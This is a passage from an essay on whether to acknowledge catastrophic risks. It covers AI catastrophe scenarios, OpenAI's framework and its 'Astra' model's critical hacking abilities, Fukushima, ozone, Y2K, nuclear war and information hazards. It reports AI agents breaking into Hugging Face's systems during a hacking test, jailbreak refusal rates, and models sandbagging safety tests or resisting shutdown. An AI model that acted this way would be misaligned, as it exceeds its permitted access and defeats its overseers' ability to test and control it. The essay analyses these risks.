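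Their proposal builds on American terrorism insurance. In a 2024 survey, a federal programme asked insurers what they would have to pay if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. It gave the street corner, the date and hour, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. No such attack has ever happened, and the insurers didn't have to think it likely in order to do the sums. Carpenter and colleagues want something similar for AI, in six steps:

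1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit organisation or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. It sends the story to a community of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, and they estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and real events into a single estimate of the risk.
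5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to stop a story from getting a high probability just because it is frightening. An underwriter can read a vivid account of human extinction and still put its probability close to zero. Tom could do this job, as long as he read the story before giving his probability.

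Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much expected loss an analyst misses if she never speculates. Suppose the imagined catastrophes together happen once a century and cost $10 billion each time, and she would have thought of a fifth of that risk anyway. The full expected loss is $100 million a year, and she misses $80 million of it. This assumes the underwriters' estimates are right on average, which nobody can check against catastrophes that have never happened. If the underwriters are too anxious, as the paper concedes they might be, the analyst who never speculated could be closer to the truth.

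The stories are useful even if the numbers are poor. A good one suggests a precaution by showing where someone could have acted differently. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist asks an AI system for help in making a poison. Carpenter and colleagues suggest monitoring AI systems for such requests and having the security services check laboratories for the materials when one appears. They admit that malicious people might learn from the stories too.

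### What OpenAI could not rule out

Some AI companies have built the argument into their own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

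OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, when its models were far less capable. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. Tests over the previous few days had left OpenAI no longer confident that Astra was below that level, though it did not claim that Astra had reached it.

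This puts the burden of proof where Price wants it. Anthropic had a similar rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It explained that a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a danger threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below one. In the accompanying report, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard, almost the same words OpenAI later used. It applied the standard as a precaution and reserved the right to relax it if further tests were reassuring.

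OpenAI's admission immediately led it to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. The company also began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted on its own, including in training, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI reported on 18 August that a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

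It is hard to say how much the admission achieved by itself, because OpenAI cited both the early evidence about Astra and an earlier attack by its own agents as reasons for slowing down. The agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the attack to make its training systems more secure. It held its largest training run back for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

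By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. OpenAI decided to release Astra but, at first, to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

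The Astra case is good evidence that admitting a danger can trigger precautions when a company has decided in advance what it will do. It is weaker evidence that admitting the risk of extinction would have the same effect. OpenAI admitted that a model might have a certain ability, which its staff could test for within weeks, but nobody can run a similar test of whether AI will one day kill everyone.

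### Precaution without belief, and belief without precaution

People often take the right precaution for reasons other than preventing a catastrophe. An executive who thinks human extinction is a fantasy would still want to stop his company's AI agents from breaking into other firms, if only to avoid lawsuits. Huang wants AI companies to invest in safety engineering even though he rejects predictions of doom.

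If a precaution also brings an ordinary benefit B, it is worth taking when prL + B is greater than C. Suppose the $1 million precaution also saves $600,000 by preventing everyday security breaches. The remaining $400,000 is worth paying if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 12,500. Someone who puts the chance at zero will not pay it. If the ordinary benefit were $1.2 million, the precaution would be worth taking whatever one believed about catastrophe.

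So people need to acknowledge the possibility of catastrophe only for precautions that ordinary benefits don't justify. Companies probably have ordinary reasons to make AI agents less likely to hack other companies, but they might not abandon a profitable model that has never caused any trouble unless they believed it was dangerous. Even then, a company might abandon the model because the law required it to, in which case only the lawmakers would have needed to believe in the danger.

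Acknowledging a danger doesn't guarantee precautions either. The *Challenger* engineers warned of the danger in writing six months before the launch, and Thiokol's managers at first agreed to recommend a delay but then gave in to NASA. If Marks is right about the race between AI developers, many of the people building these systems already believe the systems are dangerous and build them anyway.

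Written rules help only so much. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the recommendation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearly better than the old one but not "much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked. When OpenAI tested its model Astra with prompts designed to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI judged that this, combined with its other layers of protection, was good enough for release, but someone else might have decided to wait because of the remaining 8.5%.

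### Too many catastrophes to prepare for

Anyone can invent catastrophes faster than governments can prepare for them. The threshold formula seems to make this worse, because even a tiny chance of a large enough imagined loss justifies almost any expense. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and threatens a harm so vast that paying him seems sensible even if he is almost certainly lying.

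Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks people who worry about AI should stop using arguments of this kind. A commenter on Soares (2025), *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, pointed out that people often hear that they should worry about a tiny chance of disaster because the stakes are so high, and have learned to ignore it. Soares agreed that such arguments do damage. He wrote that most people who have studied the danger don't think it is tiny, and that those who think it is large should say so. Other commenters replied that some informed sceptics put the chance at 1% or less. But even 1% is fifty times the threshold in the $1 million example, where the loss was only $10 billion, so a case for precaution at that level does not depend on astronomical stakes.

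The more serious problem is that the formula compares a precaution only with doing nothing. A ministry with $10 million and a hundred worthwhile precautions at $1 million each can afford ten of them. It should choose the ten that prevent the most expected harm per dollar, and precautions against an AI takeover might not be among them. Some critics would rather spend the money on the present harms of AI. Price replies that governments have to deal with both, and that planning for them together wastes less.

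Imagining more scenarios also costs money. Carpenter and colleagues recommend writing another scenario only if the expected benefit is greater than the cost of writing and assessing it. They expect the benefit to shrink if new scenarios resemble old ones. For example, a second scenario about a car bomb would add less than the first. They also warn regulators not to impose the harshest restrictions just because someone has imagined a scenario in which the world ends.

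OpenAI's framework is more selective about which dangers to track closely. A danger qualifies only if, among other things, the company can identify a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm and can measure how close its models are to being able to do so. OpenAI puts some other dangers on a research list, including the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms in safety tests. This is different from denial, because the company can start tracking these dangers closely when it learns more. It might do so, for example, if a model became able to copy itself and resist being shut down.

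### The doomed climber

A more radical objection is that safety measures could make an AI catastrophe worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher first, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

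They apply the same reasoning to AI. They assume that AI will eventually cause a serious failure, which they define as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, and that the more powerful AI is by then, the worse the failure will be. On these assumptions, safety measures make the first failure worse by postponing it until AI is more powerful. So if people should not do what they expect to make things worse, they should not adopt those measures. The argument doesn't apply to all safety work, since aircraft maintenance checklists, for example, don't make aircraft more dangerous over time.

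The obvious reply is that good enough safety measures might prevent the failure altogether. Suppose AI without safeguards is certain to fail soon and kill 20,000 people, while AI with safeguards might fail ten years later and kill two million. The safeguards reduce the expected number of deaths only if they bring the chance of the later failure below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can ever be that good, because fallible people have to design and run them and because preventing harm takes far more precision than causing it. Even if safeguards usually kept pace with the danger, a brief lapse could allow a catastrophe.

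Cappelen and colleagues base their argument only on the first failure, which can be misleading. They discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, they should, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times as deadly. They argue that AI may be different, because a small disaster could prompt people to prevent a larger one. But if people can learn that much from a small disaster, some safety measures must work after all. Elsewhere in the paper, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can learn from AI failures quickly enough.

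Besides giving the climber chalk or refusing it, a bystander could persuade her to come down, or fix handles to the rock that she could grab as she fell. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles could be a great idea, and mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. OpenAI did something like both in August. It paused work on Astra, which stopped the climb for a while, and introduced new security measures, which also allowed it to restart its largest training run, much as chalk would let the climber go higher.

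Even if the argument is sound, it does not support denial, because it assumes that AI could destroy humanity. A bystander who is sure that the climber cannot fall has no reason to refuse her the chalk or to put up a net.

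## What past cases of denial and warning show

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan damaged the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded the site and destroyed most of its backup power. Without electricity, the operators couldn't cool the three reactors that had been running. The fuel in all three melted, hydrogen exploded inside the reactor buildings, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people.

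In the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, director general Yukiya Amano wrote that a major factor in the accident was the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". The companies that ran Japan's nuclear plants accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. Planners assumed that no plant would lose all its electricity for long, and nobody considered that several reactors might fail together. The operators at Fukushima had never trained for such an emergency and often lacked the equipment to deal with it.

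Yet people had imagined the wave. In 2002 a government research body proposed a new model of earthquakes off that coast. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, applied the model, it calculated a flood close to the one that came in 2011. According to the IAEA, TEPCO was still evaluating such results when the tsunami struck and had added no further protection. In 2012 the Japanese parliament's inquiry called the disaster man-made and found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power. Dupuy would say that they knew about the danger but did not believe in it.

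Japanese engineers took earthquakes much more seriously than tsunamis. They had designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant with wide safety margins against shaking, and the IAEA found no sign that the earthquake had damaged its main safety features. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, shut down safely, partly because its builders had put it on higher ground.

### What TEPCO was afraid of

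After critics dismissed TEPCO's first report on the Fukushima accident as self-justification, a company task force produced the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), which lists warnings that TEPCO had failed to use. In 1999 a flood cut off power at the Le Blayais nuclear plant in France. TEPCO's staff studied why the flood walls had failed but paid no attention to how easily a flood could cause a blackout. When a plant in Taiwan lost all power in 2001, TEPCO told its regulators that a similar accident was very unlikely at its own plants, and they accepted this.

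After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site to fire or explosion. The staff at Fukushima later had to improvise very similar measures, pumping in water from fire engines and running gauges off temporary batteries. Employees of TEPCO, the plant's operator, had visited American plants without noticing the new measures. Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that the country's regulator knew about them but had not passed them on.

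TEPCO also admitted it had worried that adding the safety measures would cause "social unease about current safety", affect a lawsuit that sought to revoke a plant's permit, and lead to a long shutdown. The German broadcaster DW had reported a similar admission in 2012, that TEPCO's executives feared any action might "add momentum to anti-nuclear movements".

So TEPCO thought both that a severe accident was too unlikely to need more preparation and that visible preparation would do harm. These beliefs are consistent, but the harm TEPCO had in mind was mostly to itself. A long shutdown would have cost the company a lot of money, but it would also have made a meltdown much less likely. Anyone who says that acknowledging a danger does harm should explain who would be harmed.

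Besides fear of the public, TEPCO blamed cost, extra work, managers who cared more about keeping reactors running, and the lack of a reliable method for estimating tsunami risk. The company believed a total loss of power was sufficiently unlikely, which was not strictly a denial of the danger but had much the same effect. Its confession also deserves some caution, because a company trying to regain public trust had reason to sound repentant. Even so, TEPCO claimed only that better preparation might have prevented the accident.

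### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, though nobody had yet observed any damage. Manufacturers were using CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. In *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes*, Molina and Rowland argued that this stability would let CFCs survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

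The chemical industry called the theory that CFCs destroy ozone unproven. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they did harm. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. By the early 1980s, new calculations had cut the expected ozone loss to a few per cent, and the issue seemed less urgent.

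In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Nobody had predicted a hole in the ozone layer. A NASA satellite had measured the same loss, but its software had flagged readings that low as probable errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the loss. The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but later amendments required a phase-out. In 1988, after a scientific panel had linked CFCs to the ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

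The NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues estimated what the treaty had prevented in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009). They ran a computer model of the atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By then the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern summer. The real ozone layer is slowly recovering, and the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 level over most of the globe by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

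The figure for 2065 is based on the assumption that people would have kept making more CFCs every year while they watched the ozone disappear for decades. Some governments would surely have acted before then, even without a treaty. The figure for 2020, which is still bad, is easier to believe.

Ozone is a strong case for acknowledging a danger early, though the warning was not enough by itself. Eleven years of warnings led to little more than a partial ban on spray cans, and the treaty came only after Farman's team had found real damage. But because of Molina and Rowland's work, scientists in 1985 already suspected CFCs. Prevention was also unusually easy, because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes. The most advanced AI also comes from a few companies, but it is less clear what they could sell instead.

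### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that banks, power stations and telephone networks could fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the warnings had been unfounded.

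Successful precautions make the warning that prompted them look mistaken, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Unfortunately, this makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a forecast prevented what it predicted or was a false alarm.

Suppose someone thinks the Year 2000 computer danger was equally likely to have been real or imaginary. If it was real, a country that did nothing had an 80% chance of serious breakdowns, and a country that repaired its computers had a 5% chance. If it was imaginary, neither country would have had serious breakdowns. If she learns that a country made the repairs and had a quiet New Year, then by Bayes' rule her belief that the danger was real should fall only from 50% to 49%, because a quiet New Year was likely either way. If she learns instead that a country did nothing and had a quiet New Year, her belief should fall to 17%.

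The economist John Quiggin pointed out in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare for the Y2K bug came through about as well as those that had spent heavily. He concluded that much of the effort had been unnecessary. Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that did little depended less on computers, and that many of them ran software that American companies had already fixed.

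Another way to check is to look at computers that nobody repaired properly. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a program got women's ages wrong after New Year 2000 and gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Before 2000, many engineers also set the clock forward on copies of unrepaired systems and found faults. The danger to some systems was therefore real, but whole societies were probably never likely to collapse.

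The American swine flu campaign of 1976 looks much more like a false alarm. A new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, and the vaccine seems to have given a few hundred of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came, even to countries that had vaccinated hardly anyone, and the vaccination campaign did more harm than the disease.

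Newman's team needed a model because nobody can observe an Earth that kept using CFCs. Similarly, if AI never causes human extinction, people could argue indefinitely about whether the precautions worked or the danger was imaginary. They could get some evidence by testing AI systems in isolation with and without a particular safeguard, much as engineers tested computers for the Y2K bug by setting their clocks forward. But they would learn only about the failures they had thought to test for.

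### Thinking about nuclear war

The case for refusing to think about a catastrophe, or at least to consider causing one, is strongest for nuclear war. Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, thought about nuclear war anyway. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he listed possible outcomes, from two million dead and an economy that recovers in a year to 160 million dead and a recovery that takes a century. He called these outcomes tragic but distinguishable, and argued that if one was much worse than another, it made sense to work for the less terrible one, for example by building fallout shelters.

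James Newman, a writer on mathematics who reviewed Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* for *Scientific American* in 1961, called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and wondered whether Kahn really existed. The serious objection behind these insults is that a president who reads that his country could recover from a nuclear war may be more willing to risk one.

Kahn offered the magazine a reply on thinking about the unthinkable, but its editor, Dennis Flanagan, turned it down, saying it would be more useful to think about the thinkable. Kahn titled his next book, published in 1962, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. It begins with Victorian England, where, he wrote, the trafficking of girls into prostitution had lasted partly because respectable people would not discuss it. He thought nuclear war was possible whether or not anyone discussed it. It might begin by accident or miscalculation,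 and a leader who had never thought about it might then have to make decisions within minutes.

Nobody knows whether Kahn's work made nuclear war more or less likely. His argument is strongest for accidents, which can happen whether or not anyone has thought about them, while Newman's objection is strongest for deliberate attacks, which a leader has to think of before he can choose them.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has gathered evidence that leaders do set aside the option of using nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she asked why no country has used them in war since 1945, even against enemies that had none. Fear of retaliation is part of her answer, but she also thinks leaders gradually came to see using them as something a civilised country doesn't do. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow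 have to be destroyed. By the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders gave nuclear weapons little serious thought. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, did ask General Colin Powell to look into them. Powell reported that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage even one Iraqi division, and then got rid of the study.

Powell's conclusion suggests that the weapons would also have had little military use, so it is hard to tell how much the taboo contributed. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino doubted that ordinary Americans felt the taboo strongly. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013) they asked people about an attack on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

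A strong taboo on doing something is different from denying that it can happen. A parent who refuses to leave a baby alone in the bath does so because she knows that babies can drown. American leaders who would never have considered starting a nuclear war still set up a direct line to Moscow and put electronic locks on their weapons. If they had thought nuclear war impossible, they would have had no reason to do either.

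Tannenwald also gives much of the credit for the nuclear taboo to campaigners who told the public about Hiroshima and radioactive fallout. Kahn described nuclear war too, but his tables made it look more manageable. Ines might therefore do better to object to how people describe a catastrophe than to their describing it at all.

A similar taboo might help prevent an AI-backed dictatorship, because somebody would have to choose to create one. It could do much less to prevent an AI takeover that nobody wants. At most, it might make companies ashamed to build systems that could cause one.

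### Disasters that never came

Sceptics about AI can point to many predicted disasters that never happened. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS notes that *The New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but that obesity became widespread instead. Some writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people, but it now has eight billion. Lewis attributes the appeal of such stories partly to competition for attention, since scary stories draw bigger audiences than happy ones.

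Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that popular fear of technology destroying civilisation began only after the First World War. In the nineteenth century, intellectuals worried that industry would collapse when the coal ran out, but the public took almost no notice. If this is right, how widely people fear a disaster may depend more on recent events than on the arguments for it. But the essay accepts that each prediction must be assessed separately, and that people in the 1920s and 1930s were right to expect more destructive weapons.

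Some items on these lists are weaker than they look. Lewis includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, on the grounds that covid-19 killed seven million people. That figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was not far off. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war was a real threat to humanity's existence, though it never happened, so a danger can be real even if the disaster doesn't come.

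The worldspiritsockpuppet blog post *how much should the ideal person* similarly points out that when people warn of an unlikely disaster, it usually won't happen even if they are right about the odds. The post proposes keeping and scoring track records so that alarmists can't use this excuse forever. Suppose someone gives twenty unrelated warnings, each of a disaster with a 5% chance, and none of the disasters happens. If her estimates were right, there was a 36% chance of that, so her record doesn't discredit her. If she had put each chance at 50%, her estimates would have implied about a one-in-a-million chance of no disasters, and nobody should trust her next estimate.

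Predictions of human extinction are harder to score, because anyone alive to list them will find only failures. The failed predictions of famine are therefore better evidence that people exaggerate.

### Why people keep quiet

Lewis thinks people gain attention by predicting doom, but warning can also damage their reputations. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely disasters because they expected to be blamed if nothing happened.

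In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. The researchers told half that the warning would carry their name and the other half that it would be anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

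The effect is modest, and the average participant leaned towards warning in both groups. Participants were also only imagining the situation. But Caviola and colleagues found similar worries among 500 AI researchers, who might one day have to give such a warning. They asked the researchers about two dangers from AI that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. The researchers expected more criticism for warning of the unlikely, severe danger.

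People have some reason to hesitate before warning of a disaster. In one study, lawyers and judges thought a warning less justified if the disaster had not happened, even though the person giving it could not have known the outcome. The preparedness paradox makes this worse, because someone whose warning leads people to prevent a disaster may be blamed for wasting money. *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, a paper on cold fusion, adds that scientists who warn of new technological dangers may face disapproval both for being doomsayers and for holding unconventional views.

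Caviola and colleagues recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously. These could bring out warnings that people now keep to themselves, but they would also make it harder to score anyone's track record unless the organisers privately recorded who said what. Participants were also much more willing to warn when someone else already had, which may partly explain why Hubinger and Marks spoke up after Coxon.

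### Learning from famous cases

Fukushima is famous because it ended in disaster, and studying only such cases can't show how often officials are right to dismiss a danger. Suppose officials dismiss 1,000 possible dangers and ten of them turn into disasters. Someone who studies only those ten will find that officials dismissed the danger every time, and may conclude that dismissing dangers is reckless, even though the officials were right about the other 990. They may still have been reckless, if the ten disasters did more damage than the precautions they skipped would have cost, but nobody can work that out from the ten disasters alone.

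The same thing happens within a single case. TEPCO made several trial calculations of tsunami height before 2011. After the tsunami, investigators naturally drew attention to one that had come close to the actual height, but at the time TEPCO's managers had to decide which of several uncertain results to believe.

Critics of precaution also select the cases they cite. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that didn't exist, including the 1976 swine flu. In many of the others, the danger was real or still in dispute. But Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had already complained about, so their count doesn't show how often warnings in general are mistaken.

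A fairer study would start before anyone knew the outcomes. It might take every danger that engineers reported at the world's nuclear plants in a given year, record which ones managers dismissed, and follow all of them for decades. That could show how often managers are wrong when they dismiss a danger. But the result would be a poor guide to AI, because AI systems change within months and the worst outcome has no precedent.

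## How a warning can attract people to what it warns against

When officials warn the public that terrorists might poison a reservoir, terrorists hear the warning too, and some of them may not have thought of it before. Ines could worry that Ruth's story has the same effect. In the formula for a single warning, e stood for the risk a speaker adds in this way.

### Hazards of true information

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He set false information aside because many of the ways it does harm are obvious.

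Information can be dangerous at several levels of detail. Bostrom calls a blueprint for a nuclear weapon a data hazard. The bare idea that splitting atoms could power a bomb is an idea hazard, because a capable physicist who hears it may be able to work out the rest. Even when the idea and the data are already public, somebody can create an attention hazard by pointing to them as especially powerful. A vivid description may also stir impulses that a dry one would not. Bostrom also lists signalling hazards. If a topic attracts cranks, able researchers may avoid it to protect their reputations, and then nobody competent studies it.

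According to Bostrom, mentioning something anyone can look up could be dangerous because a person who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and has to search for one that will work. Suppose he has a hundred, only two of which are both devastating and within his reach. He needs a month to investigate each and has a year. If he picks twelve at random, he has a 23% chance of finding at least one of the two. Now suppose an official publishes a list of the fifty most worrying methods, which includes both but doesn't explain how to use them. If he picks his twelve from that list, his chance rises to 43%. If the list has only ten methods, he can investigate them all and is certain to find both.

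The better defenders get at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more an attacker gains from reading their conclusions. But this assumes the attacker is looking for weaknesses, and most terrorists use guns and explosives, which they already know will work.

Keeping quiet can also backfire, because an enemy who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one. (Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb project, so Stalin's government did not depend on Flyorov's guess.)

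### The message on al-Qaeda's computer

The best-known example of an attention hazard comes from a desktop computer that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had used. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought it in 2001 when he needed to replace a smashed laptop. He paid $1,100 for it and a second computer, both stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell, according to ArtsJournal's (2004) retelling of his article in *The Atlantic*.

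*PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) described hundreds of documents found on the computer, including memos that called al-Qaeda "the company". The *Wall Street Journal* said American officials had confirmed the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*.

On 15 April 1999 al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book he had been reading on biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length. Al-Zawahiri admitted that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern about how simple they were to make. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who had held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television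 in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there.

The message is good evidence that public alarm caught the attention of someone who wanted to kill a great many people, but not that the alarm made him want to. A defector testified that al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994 (Wesley, 2005, *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*). Harmouch (2026) traces the weapons programmes to a longstanding ambition, and in 1998 bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. At most, al-Qaeda learned from the American warnings which weapons to look into next.

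Al-Zawahiri was a trained surgeon, so he probably meant that he had not thought of germ warfare as practical, rather than that he had never heard of it. He was also trying to interest Atef in a new project, and telling him that the enemy feared these weapons was a good way to do it. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Both explanations could be partly right. If American officials had said nothing, al-Qaeda would still have known about Tokyo and could still have read the Western journals on al-Zawahiri's reading list, but it might have taken longer to become interested in such weapons.

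The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the programme's first scientist failed to get the materials he needed, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. In February 2002 the American commander in Afghanistan reported that his forces had examined more than 110 sites without finding evidence that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon. A later American commission thought the biological programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies had believed before the war, though it doubted some of its own evidence.

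Al-Qaeda's failure suggests that the warnings overstated how easy these weapons were to make. They may have led al-Zawahiri to pursue weapons his group couldn't make, which is better than if he had pursued something easier. But officials are unlikely to have planned that, and a richer group might have succeeded.

### What biologists publish

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) states flatly that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's biological programme. That is plausible for the programme, though not for the group's wider ambitions. The paper also cites the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in which governments renounced germ warfare. Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. Japan might have done so anyway, since its army was expanding into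 China and an ambitious doctor, Shiro Ishii, was pressing for a programme. The protocol may also have restrained other countries, so its overall effect is hard to judge.

In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse numbers made a virus that could kill vaccinated mice. Smallpox belongs to the same family of viruses, so critics said publishing the work would help anyone who wanted to defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government thought it was safer to publish, partly because other scientists might otherwise make a similar virus by accident. The paper prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Another Australian group replied that the result had been predictable, and that this was a reason not to do the experiment at all.

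A worse dispute began in 2011, when two laboratories made a bird flu virus spread between mammals. By 2018 the World Health Organization had counted 860 human cases of this flu and 454 deaths. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers, and the researchers agreed to a moratorium that authorities later mostly lifted. Supporters of the work said doctors needed to know which changes to watch for in wild viruses. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the bad actors, because secrecy that would hinder a terrorist would also make a natural pandemic harder to spot.

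Secrecy did more harm than good in a 2013 case. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins could not stop, and they withheld its genetic sequence until somebody had developed a treatment. As a result, very few laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. The danger had looked greater than it was because so few people could check those claims.

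Based on cases like these, Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to think about misuse before they start an experiment, because a public row over whether to release the results draws attention to them. Scientists should also ask how much the information adds to what is already widely available, and whether it is the hardest missing piece or one of many. If they are unsure how dangerous it is, they should be more careful, since underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

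Whether to publish an idea also depends on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers, such as hostile governments, would probably discover an easy idea themselves, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. Publishing even an easy idea can be risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers, because a lot of them would never have thought of it.

### People who build what they fear

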